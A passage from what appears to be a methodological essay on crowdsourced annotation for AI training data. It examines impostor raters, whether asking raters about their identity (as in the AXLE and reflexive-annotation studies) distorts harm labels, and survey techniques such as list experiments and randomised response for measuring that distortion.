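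Hiding the criterion also denies workers information they want about their privacy. Hydock's method is to ask workers twelve personal questions without telling them which one the researcher needs answered. Huang and colleagues recommend explaining why a study collects personal information, because workers are then less likely to lie to protect themselves. A requester could compromise by telling workers that some of their answers will decide who gets further work, and by paying those who choose "prefer not to say". This would leave gaps in the data, but missing answers are easier to handle than false ones.

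Platforms can instead collect profiles before any job depends on them, as Prolific does. A worker filling in a profile doesn't know which studies will come, but may have learned which kinds of people get more work. Profiles also go out of date. Prolific's *My participants don't match the prescreening I selected* warns researchers that a participant whose answers differ from the stored profile may still be eligible. The questions may have been worded differently, the participant may have misunderstood one of them, or their circumstances may have changed.

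The same caution applies to asking a question twice and rejecting people who contradict themselves, because an impostor who remembers the lie will pass. The check is very good at removing accidental false claims. If people have a 1 per cent chance of ticking the wrong box each time, independently, only about one of 9,800 outsiders will do it twice, and the check will reject about 4 of the 200 real members.

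Invented categories can catch people who claim everything. Hays, Qureshi and colleagues, in *Excluding Those Who Report Having “Syndomitis” or “Chekalism”*, asked 6,832 Mechanical Turk workers whether they had various illnesses, including two that do not exist. Fifteen per cent (996 people) said they had at least one of the invented illnesses. These people reported 15 illnesses on average, compared with 4 among the others. They also tended to give the same answer to questions about sleeping well and sleeping badly. Some were probably careless and others may have hoped that more illnesses would qualify them for more studies, but the method can't separate the two groups. A developer could include an invented religious movement in a list of faiths, though an impostor who wants to pass as a Muslim would have no reason to choose it.

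By the proportions Hays and colleagues report, dropping everyone who claimed an invented illness would also exclude about 21 per cent of the non-white respondents but only 13 per cent of the white ones. Some of those excluded may have lied about their race too, so the loss of real minority members could be smaller. The check also stops working when people hear about it. Hays and colleagues note that an online slang dictionary already warns readers about "bindro", a drug that researchers invented for the same purpose.

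Document checks are the most demanding option. The smartphone trial required a photograph of an identity document, proof of address and a social security number, and sent a payment card to the address by post. Of the 485 people who enrolled under these checks, only 3 gave a wrong social security number. Such checks can establish a rater's name, age and address, but an identity card seldom shows religion, class or sexual orientation. They also require details that privacy-minded workers want to withhold, so the people they deter may be real members of vulnerable groups. Checking a document when someone opens an account also doesn't show who uses the account later, because the holder could sell or lend it.

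### What a written justification adds

The raters in *Activating the Annotator* had to write at least 50 words for every label, which takes much longer than falsely ticking a box and should put off some impostors. But if the requester pays for the writing time, the effort deters them only to the extent that inventing a reason is harder than remembering one. Nisbett and Wilson's finding about onlookers suggests it may not be much harder. An impostor could also have a language model write the explanation.

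Written reasons give developers something to check, as the emails in South Dakota did, but a better-informed impostor would have named a tribe. Real members can also fail such a check, because a recent convert to Islam, or a woman whose parents rarely spoke about their faith, may describe the religion in general terms. *Detecting and Preventing Fraudulent Participation in Qualitative Research* acknowledges that most of its researchers' decisions rested on circumstantial evidence and warns against excluding genuine participants from marginalised groups. If developers rejected raters whose reasons did not sound Muslim enough, the remaining Muslim raters would have an incentive to perform their identity.

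Having to give reasons may also change an impostor's labels. A man who falsely claims to be Muslim on a form can lie once and then score every post as he sees it, diluting the group's labels with his own. But if he has to explain each score as a Muslim, he needs a persona, and his scores have to fit it. He might privately give the post about the prayer room a 2 but enter a 5 because he thinks a Muslim would be outraged. The developers would then have a caricature of Muslim opinion, with a fifty-word explanation supporting each label.

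Requiring a justification makes the problem worse for raters who conceal their identity. A Muslim woman who entered "no religion" can't mention her mosque without exposing the lie, so she will probably leave out the experience the developers hoped to learn about. Another woman might be willing to tick "Muslim" but not to describe her schooldays to a stranger, so she could leave the job or invent a less revealing story.

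Researchers could use Hydock's method to test how asking for reasons affects impostors. They would first record workers' religion at a time when nothing depended on the answer. Later, they would advertise a job for Muslims to the same workers in two versions, one asking only for scores and the other also asking for reasons. They would then count the impostors and the real Muslims who finished each version. Fewer impostors would not be an improvement if real Muslims dropped out at the same rate.

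## What happens to labels when raters are asked about identity

Asking a rater about her group may change how she labels a post, even if she answers truthfully. Two studies published in 2026 observed raters who were asked such questions, but neither had a comparison group that heard nothing about identity. The studies therefore show in detail what these raters write, but give only indirect evidence of how the questions change their labels.

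### Tagging a fairness rating with an identity

In Arzberger and colleagues' method, reflexive annotating, raters explain how their social position affects their judgement of a text as they judge it. The 30 workers, recruited on Prolific for £9 an hour, took 32 minutes on average to complete three stages. In the first they named their ethnicity, gender and ability. In the second they noted how each had helped or hindered them, for instance at work. In the third they rated the fairness of two short adverts, one for a secretary's job and one for skincare products. They then highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, and gave each one identity tags such as "Gender" or "Class" and a short reason.

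Raters therefore answered two rounds of questions about themselves, then entered the label, and then gave the reason. Arzberger and colleagues designed the second tier partly to prime raters to connect identity with their judgements. The texts also contained much that raters could object to. The job advertisement, which they reprint in full, asks for a youthful attitude, native English and impeccable grooming, and encourages women to apply because of their supposed gift for multitasking. Given the questions and the texts, most raters probably realised what the study was about.

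Some reasons support the idea that which part of a person's identity is relevant changes from text to text. One Black woman tagged a phrase about the company's male-dominated management with her gender, and a phrase in the skincare text with her ethnicity. Other tags fitted the reasons less well. Another Black woman wrote that luxury skincare might make people on low incomes feel excluded, but tagged the passage with her gender, although the list offered both "Class" and "Socio-economic Background". Arzberger and colleagues think raters sometimes fell back on familiar categories. This rater had also named her gender in the first tier, which did not ask about class. Her reason also mentioned the beauty norms women face, so the tag isn't entirely wrong, but a developer who sorted reasons by tag would file a complaint about money under gender.

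A few raters wrote almost nothing, including one man who gave only the word "Women" as his reason. Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as strategic withdrawal, a decision to stop putting effort or emotion into the task. They mention discomfort with personal questions, doubt about whether identity should matter, and pressure to work fast as possible reasons. One of the five raters they later interviewed said she had been uncomfortable sharing intimate information until she learned that Prolific would not pass it on.

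Writing a reason also led some raters to reconsider. The woman who had written about low incomes rated the job advertisement "very fair", then wrote that requiring native English could exclude people who speak it fluently as a second language. The data therefore pair a favourable label with an unfavourable reason. She might have given a lower score if she had written the reason first. She may have noticed a real barrier on second reading, or found one because the task required her to highlight something.

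Arzberger and colleagues list "performative engagement" among their method's limits but give no count or example of it, so it is unclear how they recognised it.

Without a control group, the study can't show that the identity questions caused any of this behaviour. The woman might have noticed the language requirement if someone had just asked her to reread the advertisement, and the man who wrote one word may answer that way in every job. To find out, Arzberger and colleagues would have needed some raters who skipped the first two tiers and others who highlighted passages without tagging them. But they wanted to describe how people reason about fairness, not estimate an effect, and thirty detailed responses are useful for that. The interviews are weaker evidence about discomfort, because only five of the 30 invited raters took part and the other 25 may include those who found the task most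 intrusive.

### A conversation before labelling

The experiment by Munir and colleagues does have a comparison group. It tests a procedure called AXLE, in which raters talk about their lived experience before they label anything. The 104 raters each scored ten of 30 invented posts for harm, from 1 to 5. The posts contain no slurs and can pass as ordinary opinion, but someone with direct experience of the subject might read them differently. One example is "We keep importing poverty and then wonder why poverty doesn't go away." The researchers chose posts on which experience should matter most, so they regard their results as an upper limit on AXLE's effect on ordinary data.

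Sixty raters went through the procedure. They described their connection to the topic and read about a contested situation, such as a boycott of a bakery that had celebrated a minority religious holiday. A language model then asked them about their own lives for at most five turns. If a rater answered in twelve words or fewer, the model had instructions to ask for a specific memory. Afterward, it turned the conversation into a first-person narrative of at least 120 words, which the rater could reopen while labelling. The 44 control raters skipped all this and described their connection to the topic only after labelling. Their introduction to the study did not mention lived experience.

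| Measure | Control | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm score | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| Posts labelled "clearly harmful" | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| Identity resonance | 2.94 | 3.35 |
| Spread of labels on each post (entropy) | 1.88 bits | 2.05 bits |
| Reasons grounded in the rater's own position | 20.8% | 50.8% |
| Reasons resting on the literal wording alone | 40.8% | 12.5% |

Identity resonance is the rater's own estimate, from 1 to 5, of how relevant their identity or experience was to a post. The last two rows are based on 240 reasons given by 24 of the raters. A reason counts as grounded in the rater's position if it cites a personal episode, membership of a group or a familiar pattern of talk, so recognising an old political slogan would be enough.

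When the comparison uses one average per rater, chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in a hundred for harm scores and about four times in a hundred for resonance scores. That is fairly good evidence for a small study, but not overwhelming.

The procedure had more effect on raters whom the researchers had screened as lacking direct experience of the topic. Their average harm score rose from 2.68 to 3.08, compared with 2.88 to 3.16 among the others. They also cited some part of their background in 48 per cent of reasons, up from 10 per cent. Munir and colleagues conclude that a rater's social position works like a state that a task can switch on, which would be sincere activation. But the raters had just spent several minutes describing their upbringing and had a written account of it beside the post, so they also had an answer ready when asked for a reason.

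The results differ by subject. The study doesn't report the harm scores for immigration posts, but readers can calculate them from the overall averages and the number of labels in each category.

| Posts about | Number of posts | Harm score, control → conversation | Resonance, control → conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 10 | about 2.75 → 3.09 | 3.26 → 3.36 |
| Religion | 6 | 2.53 → 3.33 | 2.89 → 3.47 |
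| Gender | 6 | 2.94 → 2.88 | 2.54 → 3.28 |
| More than one of these | 8 | 2.91 → 3.27 | 2.60 → 3.27 |

If the conversation raised harm scores by making raters' experience feel relevant, harm and resonance should rise together. But harm rose by a third of a point for immigration, where resonance hardly moved, and did not rise for gender, where resonance rose most. Every subject except immigration had only 12 raters in each group, so these patterns could be due to chance, and Munir and colleagues present the results by subject only as description.

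### Disagreement as evidence against a demand effect

Munir and colleagues accept that the higher harm scores could be a demand effect, a change in answers that arises because participants guess what the researcher wants. Their main evidence against it is the spread of the labels, which they measure by Shannon entropy. If p is the share of raters who chose a given label, then

entropy = −(sum over the five labels of p × log₂ p)

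Entropy is 0 if everyone chooses the same label and 2.32 bits if all five are equally popular. The control group's entropy was 1.88 bits, equivalent to about 3.7 equally popular labels, and the other group's was 2.05 bits, equivalent to about 4.1. The second group therefore agreed less, whereas Munir and colleagues argue that its raters would have agreed more if AXLE had simply taught them the desired answer. Carelessness would also reduce agreement, but these raters wrote as much as the control group and spent about as long on each post.

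The argument assumes that raters who want to please will all make the same guess about what the researchers want. The 24 people who labelled the posts on religion were six Muslims, six Christians, six people without a religion, three Hindus and three Buddhists. If each of them thought the researchers wanted the view typical of their own group, they would have made several different guesses. If six raters from each of two groups privately held the same range of views, but one group added a point to every score and the other subtracted one, the scores would show a difference between the groups that was absent from their private views.

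| Labels from 12 raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In private | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| When both groups perform | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.25 bits |

All twelve labels in the second row are distorted, yet the average is unchanged and the entropy has risen. The gender posts show the same pattern, with entropy rising from 1.74 to 2.11 bits. Sincere raters who remembered different experiences could also produce this pattern.

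The gender posts also account for over two fifths of the increase in entropy, although they are only a fifth of the posts. On the posts about religion and those that combined subjects, harm scores rose while the spread of labels stayed roughly constant. Munir and colleagues write that these raters moved together towards a harsher reading, which is the pattern they would expect from a demand effect. Their argument against a demand effect therefore doesn't apply to the religious posts, where harm scores rose most.

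They also report lower agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Over all the posts, alpha fell from 0.111 to 0.066. Among the 56 raters who labelled the immigration posts, more than half of the total, it rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.096. The researchers were still adjusting the conversation during that part of the study, which may have weakened its effect. Alpha fell in the two smaller parts, most sharply in the one on religion, from 0.103 to 0.001. Alpha can fall even if raters disagree no more about each post than before, because it compares disagreement about the same post with disagreement across all the posts. If raters start to call nearly everything harmful, their labels distinguish less between posts, and this can lower alpha.

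The number of raters also makes a small difference. A small sample tends to miss the rarer labels and so understates entropy, and the ten immigration posts had 36 raters in one group and only 20 in the other. The usual correction reduces the gap by about 0.06 bits for those posts, or 0.02 bits when averaged over all 30, which leaves most of the reported increase of 0.17 bits.

A bigger limitation is that the control raters were also asked about their identity. They received the same invitation to mention it in every reason, and they had to rate its relevance to each post. The experiment therefore measures what a conversation and a narrative add to that request. If the request itself distorts labels, it does so in both groups, and comparing them can't reveal the distortion.

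Some of the evidence favours sincerity. Among reasons that took up a theme from the rater's narrative, 72.7 per cent were grounded in the rater's own position. Among those with no visible link to the narrative, 30.2 per cent were, which is not clearly different from the control group. Ten of the twelve raters compared in this way wrote both kinds of reason, as one would expect of people who mention a memory when a post reminds them of it. Two ended every reason with the same fixed sentence. Several raters also used their background to justify a lower harm score. These patterns count against crude performance, but a tactful performer might produce them all.

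Munir and colleagues concede that some of the rise in identity resonance is probably a demand effect, because these raters knew the study was about lived experience. They think the harm scores are safer because the scores "do not depend on self-report". But the same raters chose the harm scores, also knowing what the study was about. The raters may also have been trying to be consistent with a description that wasn't fully theirs, since five of the twelve narratives the researchers checked contained something the conversation did not support.

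### Why asking might invite performance

Since neither study measures the effect of asking directly, the case that it distorts labels has to be an argument built from several kinds of evidence. It needs five premises:

1. Raters expect somebody to read their reasons.
2. The question signals to them that identity ought to matter.
3. A thin answer seems likely to cost them something.
4. They adjust the label as well as the reason.
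5. Their adjustments do not cancel out.

Raters are right to expect that someone will read their answers. Huang and colleagues checked the written answers in their own survey by hand and found that these made it easiest to spot people who were answering at random. One rater interviewed by Arzberger and colleagues had highlighted a passage without writing that she approved of it, because she thought this was obvious from the text, so she evidently expected a reader who would understand her. But raters can expect a reader without caring about one. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 51.3 per cent of workers knew about the account numbers that can identify them and said that this had not changed how they behave. Another rater interviewed by Arzberger and colleagues said that entering his details alone at his computer made him more comfortable, so a reader he can't see may affect him little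 more than having no reader at all.

There is quite good evidence that raters take hints from a question. Huang and colleagues found that 69.1 per cent of the workers they surveyed wanted to know the purpose of a subjective question when it confused them, and a request to explain a label by identity suggests a purpose. Even a slight hint can change answers. In *Telling what they want to know*, students explained cases of mass murder on a questionnaire that identified the researcher as either a social scientist or a personality psychologist, and they tailored their explanations to the researcher's interests. Some researchers already take precautions. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of 109 workers who labelled tweets for misogyny, put its demographic questions last because earlier work had found that asking them first could influence later answers.

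Tailoring an explanation isn't necessarily dishonest, however. A murder has causes in both the killer's circumstances and his character, and a student can truthfully mention whichever the researcher studies. Similarly, a rater who is asked about her background may truthfully describe her schooldays and leave out the clipped tone that also annoyed her. A weak hint may also have little effect. In the 120 reasons that Munir and colleagues examined from their control group, no rater based a judgement on belonging to a group, although the instructions had invited them to mention their identity each time. An optional invitation apparently affects explanations much less than a long conversation does, and a compulsory question probably falls between the two.

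Workers have reason to worry about giving answers that a requester dislikes. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that some workers avoid studies with several sessions because they fear that a late rejection would damage their record. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 22.4 per cent said that a requester had unfairly rejected their work because they answered too fast. One of the nine workers interviewed for the misogyny study said that being subjective is "a big no-no" because many requesters refuse to pay on subjective grounds. In AXLE, a thin answer did lead to a little extra work, since the model responded with a further question.

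But this fear usually leads people to agree with the requester's rules rather than give personal testimony. One of the nine workers assumed that requesters were partly paying for his experience, but he said his standing on the platform let him use his own judgment, so he had little need to perform. Raters can also meet a word limit without mentioning themselves. In the AXLE experiment, control raters averaged 62.5 words per reason and the other group averaged 62.7, and four fifths of the control reasons that Munir and colleagues examined were about something other than the rater's own position. The third premise therefore holds only where raters believe the requester wants them to write about their identity, rather than just write enough words.

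The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because a rater can write whatever the reader seems to want without changing the score. A changed reason therefore does not show that the label changed. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compared the explanations that the same people gave when they judged a statement against a text and against an image. Among the roughly 390 pairs in which the label stayed the same, the reason changed in 157, or about 40 per cent. The researchers had picked cases in which the pattern of disagreement had shifted, so the figure would probably differ elsewhere. Their study also varied the evidence rather than the audience.

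Other research shows that the ratings themselves can change too. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Those who expected to answer for their ratings, and had heard that a supervisor thought poorly of the interviewer, gave harsher ratings than the other groups. They knew the supervisor's opinion, though, whereas a rater who has to explain her label by her identity can only guess at the requester's. One worker interviewed for the misogyny study applies requesters' definitions of hate speech even when she disagrees with them, which shows that paid raters will enter labels they don't privately agree with. But she was following an explicit rule, and a developer who wrote that rule would know that her labels could differ from her own views.

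In the same study, workers who reported the strongest commitment to acting on their principles agreed least with expert labels, with a correlation of −0.61. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* suggests that matching the experts requires workers to suppress their values. But these workers also marked more tweets as hate speech, which could explain the lower agreement more simply. Most of the labels concerned tweets that the experts considered acceptable, so anyone who marked more tweets as hate speech would tend to agree with the experts less.

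AXLE raised harm scores on 25 of the 30 posts, so whatever caused the change mostly worked in one direction rather than cancelling out. Errors from weakly held opinions don't reliably cancel either. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, which wouldn't happen if those raters had erred equally in both directions. Adjustments might have cancelled in the average for the gender posts, but they could still have pushed the groups' ratings apart, as in the invented survey about a rigged election. The AXLE experiment is too small to check this, because it included only six raters recorded as Muslim, whether they were split between the groups or all in one. A shift that doesn't cancel may also be sincere, so the fifth premise can't make up for weakness in the fourth.

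Each premise is true of only some raters. Suppose that 90 per cent of raters expect a reader, 70 per cent of those take the hint, 60 per cent of those fear a thin answer and 40 per cent of those then raise their label by a point. Then 15 per cent of all raters raise their label, and the average rises by 0.15. These percentages are invented, but they show that a plausible chain of motives may produce a modest effect, here less than half of the 0.34 that Munir and colleagues found. If only 10 per cent of the raters who fear a thin answer raise their label, the average rises by less than 0.04.

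### Label first or reason first

A rater's stated reason may influence her label more if she has to give the reason first. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested a theory that people who have not yet committed themselves conform to an audience whose views they know because it takes little effort. A rater who writes about her identity before labeling is still uncommitted, so both what she writes and who will read it can influence her label. If she labels first and can't go back, she is more likely to defend the label she gave. The label is then less exposed to these influences, but her reason is worse evidence of why she chose it.

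Arzberger and colleagues collected the rating before raters analysed the text, and their interview guide includes a question about whether raters would have liked to change it afterwards. In the AXLE experiment, raters submitted the label and the reason for each post together, so they could apparently go back to the label after writing the reason.

Asking for the score before the reason fully protects only the first score. After the first post, a rater knows she will have to explain her next score, and she can choose one that will be easy to explain as a Muslim or as a migrant. Developers could avoid this by collecting all the scores before they mention reasons, then asking for reasons on a second pass. This would cost more because raters would have to read everything twice, and the reasons would be less reliable because some raters would have forgotten why they chose a score. But no request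 for reasons could have influenced the scores.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary the identity request, the rater's anonymity and the order of label and reason together, but other studies have varied parts of this design. Braghieri's campus experiment varied the audience, and the AXLE experiment varied how much raters talked about themselves. *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* varied anonymity and timing. Its participants saw how people had answered 16 questions from a personality test and predicted their answers to 16 more. Some knew that their predictions would be anonymous, some learned before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their predictions, and others learned this only after seeing it.

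To combine the parts, researchers could randomly assign raters to eight groups, made up of every combination of these choices:

| What varies | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason requested | "Why did you give this score?" | "How did your background affect this score?" |
| Reader | Researchers can link each answer to an account | Nobody can link them |
| Order | Score first, with no way back | Reason first, then score |

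Two more groups would give scores without reasons, one anonymously and one not. The plain "why" question matters because looking for any reason can change a preference, as it did for the students who tasted jam. Without it, researchers might blame the identity question for an effect of explaining in general. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Do scores differ between the two questions? | Does anonymity remove the difference? | Does order matter? |
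|---|---|---|---|
| Raters perform for a reader | Yes | Yes, or most of it | Mainly on the first post, before they know what is coming |
| The identity question brings back relevant experience | Yes | No | Yes, if the memory comes while writing |
| Looking for any reason changes the score | No, but both differ from scores without reasons | No | Yes |
| Raters tailor only the reason | No | There is none to remove | No |

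Anonymity is difficult to arrange on a platform that pays workers through their account numbers. The researchers could give everybody in the anonymous groups the same completion code and store their answers without account numbers. They could still tell which answers came from Muslims by using previously recorded religion data to send each religious group a separate link. They would have to explain this arrangement honestly to the workers without revealing that they were comparing religions, which might not be possible.

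Anonymous raters may also take less care. A study could check for this by including some posts that nearly everyone finds harmless and some that nearly everyone finds vicious, because careless raters would mislabel these too. If anonymity changed only the labels on ambiguous posts, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation.

The screens would also need to match. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned people to five versions of a hate-speech task, some of which split the questions about one tweet across two screens, and found that the way labels were collected affected how well models trained on them performed. Raters who type a paragraph before each score are doing a different task from raters who only click. Those who give no reasons could write something unrelated to the judgement, such as a summary of the post, so that everyone types about the same amount.

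The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. The effect size that Munir and colleagues report suggests that raters' average harm scores have a standard deviation of about three quarters of a point. If so, researchers would need about 780 raters for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 points between the two questions. Showing that anonymity removes the difference would take about four times as many, because it means comparing two differences. At half an hour each and £9 an hour, 3,100 raters would cost about £14,000 before platform fees. Researchers could use fewer raters if each one first scored some posts without knowing that questions about reasons or identity would follow, because they could then compare each rater's later scores with her earlier ones.

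Researchers would also have to analyse each group separately, in case the groups' scores moved in opposite directions and cancelled out in the overall average. If the identity question raised one group's scores by 0.15 and lowered another's by the same amount, 780 raters would again be enough to detect it, provided that half came from each group. Finding 390 genuine Muslim raters in one country could be harder than paying for the rest of the experiment.

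## How far performance and strategy can be detected

The experiment outlined above would show whether asking raters about their identity changes a group's average score, but not which raters changed their scores. A woman who entered a 4 after being asked may have added a point because of the request, or she may have thought the post deserved a 4, and there is no record of the label she would have entered without the request.

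It is therefore much easier to tell whether a group's average is distorted than whether one rater's answer is. Random assignment makes large groups alike on average, so individual quirks mostly cancel out when the groups are compared, but one rater's quirks can't be averaged out. A developer who wants to delete only the bad labels has to know which individual answers are distorted.

### Taking away the audience

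The simplest way to test how an audience affects the average answer is to promise anonymity to a random half of the raters, though this works only if they believe the promise. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) review the usual remedies for socially desirable answers, giving most weight to studies that could check each person's answer against a record. They note that promising anonymity costs the researcher nothing, but that stressing it can alert people that a question is sensitive. Evidence on how well such promises work is limited. In a Norwegian election study that randomly assigned people to phone or web interviews, 4.2 per cent of those interviewed by phone overreported voting, compared with 2.8 per cent online. Crowd workers already answer on a screen, so they have that benefit before any promise of anonymity.

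Researchers can offer stronger anonymity by never collecting individual answers. In one experiment on attitudes to immigrants, participants could sign anonymous online petitions, and the researchers saw only how many people in each treatment group had signed. A requester could likewise keep only a tally of the scores from each group of raters. That would work for an audit, but fitting a reward model to one rater's choices requires a record of which choices were hers.

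Even a clear difference between the answers of anonymous and identified raters is open to dispute, because raters may take anonymity as a hint about what the researchers want. The economist George Loewenstein suggested this had happened in an early experiment, which found that anonymity changed how generously people shared money.

### Making the researcher's wishes obvious

Another approach is to leave the audience in place and tell raters openly what it hopes for. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) proposes this method for demand effects. Researchers tell one random group that they expect people who see these instructions to give higher scores than they normally would, and tell another group that they expect lower scores. If these statements influence people more than any hint already in the task, the average score without hints must lie between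 the two groups' averages. If those averages are 3.17 and 3.07, for example, raters' guesses about the purpose of the study can have moved the average by at most 0.10 points.

De Quidt and colleagues tried this on 11 standard tasks, mostly games about money, with about 19,000 online participants. The two groups differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average. The difference was close to zero for an effort task without performance pay, and 0.29 for people deciding how much to return to a player who had trusted them with money. In a stronger version, the researchers told participants they would "do us a favor" by going higher or lower. The difference then averaged 0.6 standard deviations and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06.

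The same method can put limits on the effect of an identity question:

smallest possible effect = (average with the question, pushed down) − (average without it, pushed up)

largest possible effect = (average with the question, pushed up) − (average without it, pushed down)

The conversation about lived experience that Munir and colleagues tested raised harm scores by 0.34 points. Raters' averages seem to have a standard deviation of about three quarters of a point, so if raters respond to the weaker statement as those participants did, it would move their average by about 0.1 points. If each group's average could be off by that much, the real rise would still be at least 0.14 points. The stronger statement implies that each average could be off by 0.45 points, in which case the true effect could be negative.

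The choice between the narrower and wider limits depends on how strong the hints in the task already were. De Quidt and colleagues believe that a plain sentence about expectations outweighs the hints in a typical experiment. But a rater recruited as a member of a religious minority, who has just answered five questions about growing up as one, may have received a much stronger hint than such a sentence. The private average could then lie outside the narrower limits.

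The method also assumes that people go along with the researcher. It still works if a few do the opposite, and de Quidt and colleagues found that participants mostly complied. But a rater who scores low because she doesn't want to confirm a stereotype may well react against the statement. Researchers would need to run the test separately in each group, since each may have its own idea of what the requester wants. Groups can also differ in how strongly they respond. Women responded to the stronger statement by about 0.15 standard deviations more than men, which would be enough to create or hide a small gap between the sexes.

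Most of the evidence suggests that people rarely change their answers much to please a researcher. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) reports on 2,254 people recruited through Prolific. Telling them the hypothesis changed what they thought the study was about, but not their behaviour, judgements or attitudes. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also concludes that the potential impact of these effects is limited. But this evidence covers only the wish to please researchers. A rater who exaggerates to make a chatbot stricter, or out of loyalty to her friends, isn't trying to confirm a hypothesis, so learning what the researchers expect wouldn't necessarily change her label.

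### Questions that conceal each answer

A list experiment can ask raters about distortion without exposing anyone. Researchers give half the raters three harmless statements, such as "I took a break during this job", and ask only how many are true. The other half get the same three plus a fourth, "I gave at least one post a higher score than I thought it deserved." A rater who answers "two" doesn't reveal which two are true. If the first half report 1.6 true statements on average and the second half 1.9, about 30 per cent of raters exaggerated at least once.

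The concealment is expensive, because the harmless statements add variation that has nothing to do with the question. Suppose 1,000 raters take part, 500 in each half, and the counts have a variance of 1. The standard error of the estimate is

√(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points

If the researchers ask 1,000 raters openly and 30 per cent say yes, the standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000) = 0.014, or 1.4 points

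If 40 per cent really exaggerated, the open question's estimate would be 10 points too low. The standard error of the gap between the two estimates is about 6.5 points. Even an observed gap of exactly 10 points would have a 95 per cent interval of about −3 to 23, which includes zero, so the researchers would usually miss the bias. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, they would need about 3,300 raters for each form of the question. To detect a 10-point difference between two groups' biases, they would need about 6,600 raters from each group for each form.

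The loss of precision can be larger in real surveys. *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) reanalyses a 1991 American survey that asked people how many items on a list upset them. The harmless items included petrol taxes and athletes' salaries, and the sensitive one was a black family moving in next door. The estimated share of people upset by the sensitive item had a standard error of 5 percentage points, whereas a direct question to the same number of people would have had one of 0.7. The list would have needed about fifty times as many respondents to be as precise.

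The estimate can also go wrong in two ways. The extra statement may change how people answer the others, for instance because athletes' salaries seem trivial beside it. A rater for whom all four statements are true can't say "four" without admitting to the extra one, so she may say "three". Researchers can reduce this second problem, and some of the variation, by choosing harmless statements that are seldom true of the same person.

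Randomised response hides each rater's answer behind a private coin toss. Raters who toss heads answer truthfully, and those who toss tails say yes. If 65 of 100 raters say yes, about 50 of them did so because they tossed tails. The other 15 are from the 50 or so who tossed heads, so an estimated 30 per cent of raters would truthfully answer yes. With 1,000 raters, this estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, less than half that of the list, and about 900 raters for each form of the question would be enough to detect the 10-point bias.

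Randomised response is only worthwhile if people follow the coin. Suppose ten of the fifty who get tails won't say yes to something they didn't do. The number of yeses falls to 55, and the estimate drops from 30 to 10 per cent. If half of the fifty refuse, the estimate is −20 per cent, which is impossible. Bursztyn and colleagues report that the method can produce negative estimates in this way, and that it performs poorly in many of the settings where researchers could check it. In one online study, fewer than 23 per cent of participants trusted it to keep them anonymous, although more than 79 per cent said they had fully understood the instructions. Another group of researchers found that the procedure makes a question seem more sensitive, and so makes people more wary.

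List experiments owe their better reputation mostly to studies in which they produced more confessions than a direct question did. Some of those confessions may be mistakes. Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that compared list experiments with individual records, and in both the direct question was more accurate. Among Ugandan firms, the list's false positive rate for tax evasion was about 18 per cent, against 5 per cent for a direct question, apparently because people misunderstood the task. However, 85 per cent of the evaders denied it when asked directly. In the other study, on voting, people seem to have given a plausible number without counting the items that applied to them. Crowd workers who want to finish quickly might do the same.

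Both methods work by hiding each rater's answer from the researcher, so at best they can measure distortion across a group, without identifying the raters responsible for it.

### Concealing what the question is about

Researchers can conceal the comparison they are making instead of each person's answer. Bursztyn and colleagues describe an invented story about an analyst who leaves two small children at home for three months to work abroad. Some people read about a mother and others about a father, and all say how acceptable the decision is. Nobody sees both versions, so nobody has to admit to judging mothers more harshly. For the invented post about the prayer room, half the raters could see a version that mentions a chapel instead.

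This method suits reward models, which already learn from choices between two answers. Suppose raters choose between pairs of chatbot replies to a complaint about the prayer room, and the replies vary at random in length, tone and whether they defend the room. A rater who picks a reply that doesn't defend it can say she preferred its length or tone. Over many pairs, researchers can estimate how much the defence adds to a reply's chance of being chosen. If it adds 8 percentage points here but 25 when the replies differ in nothing else, some of the difference could be performance, because everyone can see what the second choice is about. But people also give more weight to a feature when they have nothing else to compare.

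Bursztyn and colleagues describe the evidence for such designs as limited. They warn that long stories lose people's attention and that hiding the subject may fail. They also find mixed results for forgiving wording, such as telling people that behaviour varies before asking about theirs. This wording sometimes helps a little and sometimes has no effect, and in one study it made the question seem more sensitive.

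Asking raters about other people is more clearly useful. Some studies ask one group how many others would say they agree with a policy, and another group how many would truly agree. Researchers could similarly ask one group of Muslim raters what harm scores other Muslims would give, and another group what scores other Muslims would truly believe are right. Similar answers would suggest that raters don't expect much performance from each other. But people can be wrong about their peers, and a whole group may believe that its members are more easily offended than they are.

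Researchers can also predict where bias is likely. *Inference from Biased Polls* (Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2023) reports an experiment in which 75 per cent of students said they would donate a dollar to a children's hospital, but only 62 per cent did so when the choice was real. A separate panel of 39 students had rated how virtuous each of eight actions was, and the more virtuous the panel found an action, the more the other students overstated their willingness to do it. A developer could ask a similar panel from each group which score for each post would earn the most approval. If labels move towards the panel's answer when raters lose their anonymity, but do not change on posts where the panel sees no approved answer, performance becomes a better explanation than carelessness.

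### Comparing a rater with herself

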